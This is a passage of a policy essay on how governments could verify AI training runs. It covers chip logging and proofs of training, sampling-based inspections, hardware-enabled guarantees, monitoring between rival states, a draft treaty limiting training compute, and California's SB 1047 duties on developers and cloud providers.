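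The checker first tests whether the starting weights look random, as they should if training began from scratch. If it began from an existing model, the owner needs a proof for that model too. The checker then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, she loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the *k* steps with the recorded data, and compares her result with the later checkpoint. She accepts the segment if

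distance between her weights and the saved weights < δ,

where δ is a tolerance she sets in advance.

Shavit's design needs a tolerance because repeating a training segment rarely gives identical weights, even when the developer reported it honestly. Chips and their software can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding slightly, and the discrepancies grow as training continues. The tolerance has to be larger than this noise but much smaller than the gap between two separately trained models. Shorter segments accumulate less noise but require more checkpoints, and each checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes.

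If a developer has faked 20 of a run's 100 segments, a checker who repeats ten at random has a 90% chance of picking at least one fake, using a tenth of the computation of the whole run. Jia and colleagues preferred to check the segments in which the weights had changed most, because they expected forgeries to produce unusually large changes.

Other researchers soon found ways to forge these proofs. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that forgeries could pass with a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. They concluded that a provably robust version would require a better theory of how training works. Hengrui Jia was a lead author of both papers.

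Shavit's inspector faces a harder problem than someone settling a dispute over a stolen model. A developer hiding a forbidden run might be willing to spend twice the cost of honest training on a forgery, whereas a thief gains nothing if forging costs more than training honestly. The developer can also base the forgery on genuine records. Shavit defined what a sufficiently strong proof would have to achieve but left it to others to find one.

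Shavit suggested some ways to make forgery harder. Developers could be required to store a hash of their data and settings on the chip before training, when they can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. They could also be required to start every run from weights produced by a known random-number generator, so that they couldn't pass off one long run as several short ones. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that compute accounting would help, because a developer that has to explain nearly all its chip time has little left for making forgeries.

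### Proving which data went in

In July 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tackled part of the missing proof. They wanted to establish which data had produced a given model, and their main test relies on the fact that models briefly remember what they have just seen. They measured this as

memorisation of a passage = average error on unseen text − error on that passage.

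Memorisation of a passage jumps just after the model trains on it and then fades. A checker can therefore sample the data the developer lists for each segment and see whether the jump comes at the right checkpoint. If the developer invented the checkpoint or skipped much of the data, the jump will be missing or too small.

They also proposed requiring developers to derive the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. This would stop a developer from searching for a false dataset that happens to fit the real checkpoints, because changing even one character would change the order of the data, which would no longer match the pattern of memorisation.

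Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens, or word fragments, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of open models with up to a billion weights, and found that the effect was clearer in larger models. Testing 1% of the data was enough, and the new tests used about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting the compute needed to repeat any suspicious segments.

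The memorisation test was good at detecting data that the developer claimed to have used but hadn't. It could not detect data that the developer used but left off the list, because the checker doesn't know which passages to try. This is the more worrying case for a safety rule. Repeating the affected segments did reveal the extra data, but the method can still miss small additions. The checker also has to see the developer's data, code and weights.

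Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, dealt with hidden additions by recording a fingerprint of the weights after every update and repeating a random 1% of the updates. In their tests, this almost always caught data that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts large enough to meaningfully affect the model. In runs split across two chips, it made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

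Liu and Sharma built their system so that scientists could trust each other's published results. The largest model they tried had about 2 billion weights, while Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. Their working version also depends on a sealed program that they assume the trainer can't alter or imitate. That assumption may be reasonable when the trainer is an academic competing for a place on a leaderboard, but it is much riskier when the trainer is a government with its own hardware laboratories.

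Other researchers have described a way to control the numerical noise caused by differences between the trainer's chips and the auditor's, so that the auditor can reproduce a run on different hardware (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024). With less noise, the auditor can set a tighter tolerance, which makes a run harder to forge.

Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need to repeat any part of the training run. They prove cryptographically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the data that went into it. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can prove each update in turn and fold the proofs into a single certificate for the whole run. In 2023, Shavit considered such methods far too slow for large models. Liu and Sharma still thought so in September 2026, citing a system that needs up to a second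 per update for a model with just 10 million weights. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more hopeful in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026).

### A register of chips

Inspectors would pick chips from a register of owners, much like the one in the Asterisk essay. Shavit wanted an international group of governments to keep the register and record chips from the factory onward. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough to train large models efficiently. Monitors would count the chips at these plants and follow them through cutting and packaging to their first owner. The last recorded holder would have to explain any missing chips. He saw this as an extension of the tracking that companies already did to comply with American export controls.

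The register would be incomplete from the start. Owners already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to find some of them. Shavit acknowledged that, because of these chips, the system could reliably detect only runs above a certain size. That minimum size has probably risen since. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a review published in June 2025, estimated that it would take one to five years to get chips to log their weights, so the many chips installed in the meantime will need retrofitting or replacement.

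### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a forbidden run uses a share *f* of the chips on the register, and inspectors examine *n* chips at random. Each inspection misses the run with probability 1 − *f*, so

chance of a catch = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If the run uses 1% of the chips, 230 inspections give a 90% chance of finding at least one of those chips, and 460 give a 99% chance. If it uses 0.1%, a 90% chance takes about 2,300 inspections.

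The number of inspections needed to detect a prohibited training run depends on the share of chips it used, and hardly at all on the total number of chips. Inspectors need about 230 inspections to detect a run that used 100 of 10,000 chips, or 100,000 of 10 million. But a run of a fixed size uses a smaller share as the total grows, so detecting it takes more inspections as the world's stock of chips increases.

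This simple version assumes that the register is complete and that the owner can't predict or influence which chips the inspectors choose. It also assumes that every chip in the run holds evidence and that the inspectors recognise it.

Shavit's formula accounts for chips that have no snapshot by chance. If a chip records one snapshot every ten days on average and spends 30 days on a run, it has a 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, chance of recording at least one during the run. Replacing *f* with 0.95*f* raises the number of inspections from 230 to about 240.

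The closest example in his paper is PaLM, a model that Google announced in 2022. Repeating its training in 30 days would take 987 H100s running at full speed, just under 1% of a stock of 100,000. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to carry out 2,980 inspections a year, or about 245 every 30 days, to have a 90% chance of catching such a run within a month of its end. The table gives more of his results, and its last two rows are for hypothetical larger versions of Chinchilla.

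| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 30 days | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 121 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 987 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla with 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 3,830 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla with 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^26 | 49,000 | 60 | 6,020 |

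Small training runs take a great deal of work to find. With 10 million chips in the world, looking for a run the size of GPT-3 would mean inspecting nearly a quarter of the chips every year.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic because Shavit assumes that the chips run at full speed. At a more realistic 40%, a developer would need two and a half times as many chips and would be easier to catch. But the figures are too optimistic in another way, because a snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove a violation. The developer could have stopped there and stayed within the rule, so the 90% chance of detection applies only to runs that reach twice the threshold. To catch runs at the threshold itself, inspectors would have to plan for a threshold half as high and do about twice as many inspections.

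Using fewer chips for longer does little to help a developer avoid detection. If it used 0.1% of the chips for 300 days instead of 1% for 30, each inspection would be a tenth as likely to find a chip used in the run, but inspectors would make ten monthly rounds instead of one. The chance of detection would still be about 90%. Shavit found that stretching out a run reduced the chance of detection by less than 5%, even when the run took 100 times as long.

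Several owners could also lend a few chips each to a shared run, so that the run used only a small share of each owner's stock. A government might order its companies to do this. Inspectors would then have to sample from all owners as a single pool, which is practical only for the largest runs.

The logs also help detect very short runs, which a count of chips would miss. A run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP using all of Colossus 2 would take about four days and pass a threshold of 10^26 FLOP after two. Each chip would have an 18% chance of recording a snapshot in the last two days. If the logs were intact, an inspector who arrived weeks later and examined 12 chips would have a 91% chance of finding at least one of these snapshots.

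Shavit compared the inspection workload with the IAEA's. He imagined 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10^25 FLOP. Detecting such a run would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors doing 1,000 each. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. But 1,000 inspections a year is about four every working day, and each includes an expert search for tampering. Inspectors could perhaps manage that in a central laboratory, but probably not while travelling between data centres.

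### Trade secrets and privacy

The inspector would see hashes instead of the developer's data or weights. To check a training record, the inspector and developer would use a "trusted cluster", a group of chips with no connection to the outside world. The developer would load the files, and the cluster would check that they matched the hashes, rerun the chosen segments and report only whether the record had passed. It could then run agreed tests, such as checking whether the model exceeded a permitted score.

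Both sides would have to trust the cluster not to leak secrets or give false results. They might also need a separate cluster for each type of chip. This seems manageable for a regulator and a domestic company, but rival governments would find it much harder to agree on who should build and guard the machines. There has been some progress on the software. Lawfare reported that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic had demonstrated a check in which the parties could inspect each other's code.

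The design doesn't monitor personal computers, because Shavit thought that policing what people do on their own machines would be unacceptable. As a result, it can't detect small training runs or stop anyone from copying and using a dangerous model once it exists.

Shavit also worried about the cost to developers, who would have to pause chips, store checkpoints and pay for the repeated segments. He thought they would accept a 1% overhead far more readily than a 20% one. The 19% slowdown that Liu and Sharma reported would be expensive for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, although inspectors might not need a fingerprint after every update.

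### Can the owner tamper with the chips?

Shavit accepted that a skilled owner with unlimited time alone with its chips could defeat their security features. His inspectors therefore examine chips in person instead of relying on reports sent over the internet. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, so a sampled chip from a forbidden run should contain either a snapshot or signs of interference.

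This is a sensible approach, but some attacks leave no visible damage. An attacker can sometimes work out a chip's secret keys by measuring how long its calculations take, and then use them to fake the logs. A flaw that allows this could affect every chip of the same model. The 90% chance in the formula would then mean very little, because inspecting more chips doesn't help if all their logs are false.

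The chips would also have to refuse any firmware that the manufacturer hadn't approved, including old versions without logging. Nvidia did something similar in 2021 to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards, but it accidentally removed the limit in a software release and had to restore it. In a dispute between states, inspectors might suspect the manufacturer of helping its own government. Shavit recommended that chip designers use published security designs, which every side could examine for back doors.

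### What has changed since 2023

Developers can now spread training across distant sites more easily. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that newer methods need so little communication between machines that each site can look as if it is doing ordinary computing. This is a bigger problem for efforts to find large data centres than for Shavit's design, because a registered chip would log its weights wherever it was. But the same methods make unregistered hardware more useful. In 2023, an H100 could exchange data with other chips about 14 times as fast as a top gaming card, which was a major reason nobody trained large models on gaming cards. As that speed matters less, someone could hide larger runs on hardware outside the register.

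Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, is harder to check. The model produces much of its own training data during training, so a developer can't commit to the data in advance. Shavit noted this difficulty, and Choi and colleagues said their method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. A developer could save the attempts and let a checker repeat the updates, but the checker would also need evidence that the model had produced those attempts and that the scores were genuine.

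The work is also split between different machines. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss open model, describes a system in which one group of chips updates the weights and sends them to another group that generates the attempts. The software that scores the attempts runs on ordinary processors in a separate cluster. Snapshots from the AI chips would capture the changing weights but not the scoring, which determines what the model learns to do.

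Developers now use a great deal of compute after training, partly because many models give better answers when they work on a question for longer. A limit on training compute doesn't cover this, so even perfect enforcement would control less of what a model can do than it would have in 2023.

Chips that run a finished model also hold its weights and would produce snapshots. These snapshots should be fairly easy to check, since the weights no longer change and the same portion of the model should give the same hash each time. But chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning do much the same work as chips serving customers, while their weights keep changing. An inspector would have to distinguish between the two uses, and some later designs try to do so from outside the chip. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, for example, proposes recording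 the traffic between machines.

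## Checking data centres between rivals who do not trust each other

Shavit's design relies on chips that record their own work accurately. A government checking a rival's data centres may not believe those records, because the rival's own companies may have made the chips. The rival will worry that the inspectors want to steal its models or sabotage its machines. Since 2025, researchers have published several designs meant to work despite both suspicions. Many of the parts exist, but nobody had assembled them into a working system by mid-2026.

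In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would inspect the other's data centres. Here, "the host" means the country whose data centres are being inspected. Inspectors must confirm that the host's declared chips do only the work it has declared, and they must look for undeclared compute.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a host that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing a secret project in a declared data centre, but only a 40% chance of finding a secret data centre. The host will build the secret data centre, so the high detection rate at declared sites will do little to prevent cheating.

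### Six layers of checks

That study describes six largely separate ways to check work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. It came out in July 2025 and draws on 18 interviews with experts. Its lead author, Mauricio Baker, also wrote the comparison with nuclear arms control.

| Layer | What inspectors would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of each chip's work | The host may have made the chips or tampered with them |
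| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The best versions need redesigned networking equipment |
| Sensors | Readings of power use, temperature and the like | The readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate disclosures by staff | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Contradictions and slips | Staff may lie convincingly |
| Intelligence agencies | Information from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check it |

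The chip layer depends on secure boot, which stops a chip from running unapproved system software. Approved software could make the chip sign a certificate for each model, recording the code and data that produced it. Many chips already have some version of secure boot, but its record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security rating. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

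Separate devices avoid the worst of this problem because they can be simple, and both sides can examine the design. A network tap copies random samples of the data passing between chips, and inspectors check whether the samples fit the declared work. However, the fastest links are harder to tap because they are proprietary and often share a package with the chip. A tap further from the chip is easier to install but captures less of the data.

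Sensors would support an account of chip time like the one in a level 3 audit. Secure computers would repeat a sample of the declared work, much as in Shavit's design, to check that it is genuine. Inspectors would then compare the power the site used with the power that all the declared work should have used. If this comparison were accurate to within 5%, the uncertainty at Colossus 2 would still leave room for two hidden runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Sensors are therefore most useful while a small amount of hidden computing can do little harm, but the same amount will be able to do more harm as training methods improve.

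The last three layers need no new technology. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a large secret project would need many people to keep quiet. A formal programme could show employees some of what their employer had declared, let them meet inspectors regularly and in private, and pay rewards for reporting breaches. But AI is taking over more of the engineering, which leaves fewer people who could report one.

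The study argues that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. I would not count them as six independent chances of catching a cheat, since taps and sensors both need secure computers to analyse their data, and a single flaw in those computers could defeat both. The human layers add a different kind of check, because everyone who helps to defeat a device becomes a possible informant.

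### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

James Petrie and colleagues have proposed a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that handles everything going in or out. The second processor could count operations, record hashes of the training data, and sign a statement that the work had followed a rule. If someone broke in, the device would erase its secret keys and could blow fuses to disable the chip.

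*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version would work, but expected strong physical security to take several years.

A FlexHEG could also enforce rules by requiring the chip to have a licence that must be renewed regularly. Without renewal, the chip would stop or slow down. In a similar design from the research organisation RAND, an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal speed. Chips with this feature would be of little use in a secret data centre, because nobody would renew their licences. But a foreign government that controlled the licences could shut down much of a country's AI industry, and few states would accept that.

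One remedy is to require approval from most or all of a group of governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests a milder option, in which the host issues its own licences and the inspectors see each one. The inspectors would learn about every chip in use but could not turn any off.

### The Oxford scheme

Robert Trager, who led the proposal for an International AI Organization, also worked on a plan for checks between hostile states. *Verification for International AI Governance*, which he published with Harack and other colleagues in July 2025, is deliberately based on difficult assumptions. These are that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that treaties might cover secret military work.

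Inspectors would first confirm that the host's data centre contained the declared equipment, connected as declared. Cameras and other sensors would then watch for tampering. Small devices in the network would compute hashes of the data passing through and send the hashes to the inspectors, while the host kept the data.

Later, the host would encrypt the data and send it to a neutral data centre that both sides had helped to build and guard, preferably in a third country. The centre would work much like Shavit's trusted cluster, releasing only the results of its checks and then deleting the data. It could repeat parts of a training run or carry out the inspectors' own tests, for instance to look for forbidden training data. The host wouldn't see these tests, so it couldn't prepare for them.

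The network devices only copy and hash data, so that both sides can trust them. Nobody can fully check a leading AI chip without destroying it, and its makers guard the design closely. Older manufacturing methods are enough for a device this simple, and the two sides could inspect it or make it together. Confidential computing could produce the hashes instead. This feature of some existing AI chips lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. The host could use both methods, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the evidence from the other.

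Harack and colleagues thought separate devices might take only months of concentrated work to design, build and install, compared with several years for new chip features. This looks optimistic, since they also list the cost, difficulty and speed of installing such devices at scale as unanswered questions. Overall, they judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025 but could after five years of serious effort. They expected rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then.

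The scheme has some large gaps. Recording everything that chips send each other is impractical, so the devices would probably record only the data entering and leaving a "pod" of dozens to hundreds of chips. The scheme also can't fully check a model that uses the internet while it works, as many AI agents do.

The neutral data centre, which would hold secrets from both sides, may be the hardest part. Harack and colleagues know of no public solution for securing such a place against the most capable governments. Each side might insist on being able to wipe or destroy the machines if the other tried to seize them.

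Automated tests will sometimes give unclear results. A human assessor could then examine part of the data inside the neutral centre and send out only a yes or no. But the assessor's memory can't be erased like a computer's, so the host might want to ban them from working for any AI company for years afterwards. In extreme cases it might want them to live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

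### Fingerprinting what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) gives a more detailed design for the hashing device. Every cable carrying information into or out of a cluster would pass through the device, so the host couldn't send out the results of secret work without leaving a record.

The device first removes places where the host could hide a message. Internet traffic carries labels, such as connection numbers, that the sender can partly choose. The device replaces these with random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two to produce each random number. The device also releases traffic on a fixed schedule, because the host could use the timing to send a signal.

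It then hashes the contents and sends the inspectors only the hashes. An inspector could guess a very short message by hashing every likely possibility, so each hash has to cover a longer stretch of data.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Simple glass components split the light in the optical fibres, so each side receives its own copy of what the other's equipment sends. The host can confirm that only hashes go to the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the host hasn't altered the hashes.

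Inspectors would later pick some hashes at random. For each one, the host would have to produce the original requests and answers, and a separate secure facility would run the requests again to see whether the answers matched. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. They ran a small software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other teams have built equipment that cleans traffic at that higher speed, and the German stock exchange uses similar taps to monitor trading. They estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to produce a demonstration.

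They also calculated that the host of a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips answering customers at full capacity would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of data a year. Hard disks for that would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The inspectors would need up to 200 petabytes for the hashes. Both storage figures assume a very wasteful way of packaging the data, and the real ones could be far lower.

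The design doesn't find secret data centres or judge whether declared work is allowed, and it assumes that someone else is guarding the building against hidden transmitters. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out, not to stop the work itself, so a host could still gain from a secret computation whose useful result was very short.

The largest remaining gap is that a cluster could hide information inside a model's ordinary answers. Closing this gap requires repeating the model's work exactly, so that any altered answer stands out. Several teams have made progress on this, but they have not yet solved it for every system a host might use.

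### Finding undeclared compute

None of these devices helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can still find most sites with 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is trying to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

The table lists their findings and how long each site would take to reach three compute thresholds if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed.

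| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | Days to 10^24 FLOP | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Large, and unusual for a building of its size | 3 | 29 | 290 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Similar to a hospital's or a supermarket's | 29 | 290 | 2,900 |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 290 | 2,900 | 29,000 |

This is fairly reassuring for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because a site too small to notice would need years to reach it. It is much less reassuring for 10^25 FLOP, which 1,000 chips could reach in under ten months.

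Satellite images are most useful for large sites because of their cooling equipment. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in such images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. This was a single experiment, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres because they show which customers draw a large, steady load day and night. But cryptocurrency miners, metal smelters and chip factories also draw such a load, and millions of ordinary businesses use at least as much electricity as a site with 100 chips. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a cheating host could prevent.

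Outsiders can already learn a fair amount about the largest sites. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That is equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. A foreign government would know from this estimate that the site was worth inspecting, but not whether Huawei was training models there.

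Sales records cover small sites as well as large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, a much larger share than it had matched to particular buildings. They guess that further work would leave around a million chips without a known owner. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, though a very high one.

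New chips should be easier to track. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. With a register like Shavit's, inspectors would only have to search for chips sold before the agreement began.

Inspectors can confirm a suspicion only if they know which building to visit, and whistleblowers and spies matter most for finding it. A host that hides a building will usually need more contractors and suppliers, any of whom might talk. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images and surprise visits as supplements. A determined host could evade them, but doing so might expose it to other checks.

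Some critics doubt that any of this can last. Milton Mueller argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling computers in general. His objection would be strong if people could train frontier models on thousands of ordinary gaming machines. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such machines out of their analysis. Baker and his co-authors accept that checks on AI chips would fail in that case, though informants might still help. It is still unclear whether training over slow connections can keep up with the frontier.

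### Which methods work now

In an April 2026 survey, Ansari rated 20 of these methods by how close they were to being used. In a July survey, Koopmanschap and Barten asked which would keep working as dangerous training came to need fewer chips. The table gives Ansari's ratings for the main methods and the most important thing each would miss.

| Method | Readiness | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
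| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | Work on a developer's own chips |
| Power monitoring | Usable now, roughly | Small sites, and what the power is for |
| On-site inspections | Usable now | Unknown sites, and work between visits |
| Register of chips | Needs engineering | Older chips that nobody registers |
| Remote checks of a chip's location | Needs engineering | What the chip is doing |
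| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Chips without the feature |
| Proof of how a model was trained | Needs research | Work that produces no declared model |
| FlexHEGs | Needs research | Chips outside an enclosure |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | Runs on chips outside the system |

The location check is the most promising of the methods that need only engineering. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network would help catch smuggled chips, but it would not show what they compute.

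New chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. If work had begun in April 2026, they would become common between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari worries that this may be too late, because governments can require such features only while a few friendly countries make nearly all advanced chips. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, that advantage erodes by about 2032.

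The surveys disagree about the main difficulty. Ansari thinks the methods a treaty most needs are the least ready. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could already control the chips they know about, and that secret sites are the harder problem. Much of this disagreement comes from what they would let inspectors do. If monitoring leaves doubts about a data centre, Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors shut it down, which requires very little technology. A certification scheme is supposed to let approved work continue, so it can't rely on shutting down every doubtful site and needs more of the methods that Ansari considers immature.

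### A treaty to stop training

In November 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and colleagues took the simpler course in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which uses the same tools to enforce a ban. Regardless of its safety record, no developer could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP or use more than 10^23 FLOP to improve an existing one. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal but monitored.

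The treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a five-hundredth of what Epoch AI estimates Grok 4 used, so the treaty would end frontier training as companies now practise it. Koopmanschap and Barten list two far looser proposals, which would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, more than any known model has used, and require a licence above 10^25.

Under the draft treaty, owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would move their chips into monitored facilities. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned amount of computing. Inspectors would work on site, using cameras, sensors and repeated samples of declared work. The treaty would also restrict exports to countries that hadn't joined, protect whistleblowers, and track chip production and where AI researchers worked.

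If inspectors couldn't establish what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Checking that chips are off is far easier than verifying the content of a training run, and it reveals no secrets. However, at $2 an hour for each chip, leaving 100,000 H100s idle would cost their owner $4.8 million a day.

The low limits make secret sites a much bigger problem than they would be for a certificate that applied above 10^26 FLOP. A hidden site with 100 chips could break the ban in about ten months, and satellites would almost certainly miss it. The treaty would therefore depend heavily on sales records and informants, at least until most of the older chips had worn out or come under monitoring.

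### Cost, spying and false alarms

The sensors and taps could be expensive because there are so many chips. Nvidia was on course to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, so a device for every chip would mean making and installing millions. One device per rack would cost much less but give less precise readings. That may be a reasonable compromise for a certificate with a high threshold.

Espionage is a more serious objection. A rival's sensor inside a data centre could contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage. Very detailed readings of a chip's power use can also reveal some of the data it is processing. Designers reply that the devices can be simple and identical on both sides, with published designs and no internet connection. The host could take apart a random selection of them and limit the power readings to totals for many chips. It could also escort inspectors, as states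 do in nuclear inspections, and keep AI data centres away from military sites.

These precautions seem adequate for a power meter but less so for the neutral data centre, where one successful attack could expose a country's best models. States might begin with commercial models, where a leak would do less damage, and add military ones only after the system had withstood years of attempts to break it.

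False alarms could also undermine an agreement. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power, network and chip-activity data with 95% accuracy, but nobody has tested it systematically against people trying to disguise their work. If such software wrongly flagged 5% of innocent jobs, it would raise about 500 false alarms in 10,000 jobs. If five of those jobs broke the rules, there would be about 100 false alarms for every real breach. Nobody has published an error rate for detection from power use alone.

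*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests responding in steps. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation and then investigate more closely. If doubts remained, they could demand more intrusive checks, a temporary pause or a partial penalty. For a serious breach, other states could impose sanctions, cut off chip exports or stop complying themselves.

They would also have to decide whether a company had acted alone or with its government's help. The study proposes requiring governments to report breaches on their own territory, which they should usually notice before foreign inspectors do. If a government did not report a breach, the others would have some reason to think it was involved.

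## California's SB 1047: audits joined to duties on cloud providers

A government that regulates companies on its own territory does not need most of the equipment designed for rivals to check on each other. It can order developers to hire auditors and require cloud companies to record who rents their chips. In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have done both, SB 1047 by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It is still the closest a legislature has come to enacting the whole scheme, because it would have put duties on developers, auditors and compute providers.

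### Which models the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The compute threshold was ten times the one in the EU AI Act. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models.

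The bill's $100 million cost threshold could have excluded many models. Renting H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million with 16-bit numbers, but only about $70 million with 8-bit numbers, which is below the threshold. The agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar amount, which would have risen only with inflation. As computing became cheaper, developers could have trained ever larger models without reaching it.

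### What developers and auditors had to do

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause critical harm and keep records that let others repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Each year a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance for the state's attorney general.

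Developers would have written their own protocols, much as companies choose their own limits under ISO/IEC 42001. But the bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care, and a court could have considered whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of others with similar models. A developer with unusually lax limits could therefore have been in breach even if it followed them.

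The bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor could see unredacted documents, and had to assess the developer's internal controls and report any breaches. The developer would publish a redacted version of the report, and the attorney general could ask for the full one. The state agency was to write binding rules on auditing, including auditors' independence, by 2027.

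The bill didn't provide for accrediting the auditors. It didn't create a certificate either, so developers had none to lose automatically after a bad audit.

### What cloud companies had to do

The duties on compute providers applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", which meant machines on a fast network with a combined top speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to:

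- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for;
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model, and repeat these checks each time it came back;
- log the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the machines, and when;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly whatever the customer was using to train or run models.

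The bill's definition of a cluster left the same gap as Executive Order 14110's. A cloud company with a single site of 30,000 H100s could have hosted a run of 10^26 FLOP without being subject to any of these duties. In 2024, few sites anywhere were large enough to count as clusters.

### One training run under the bill

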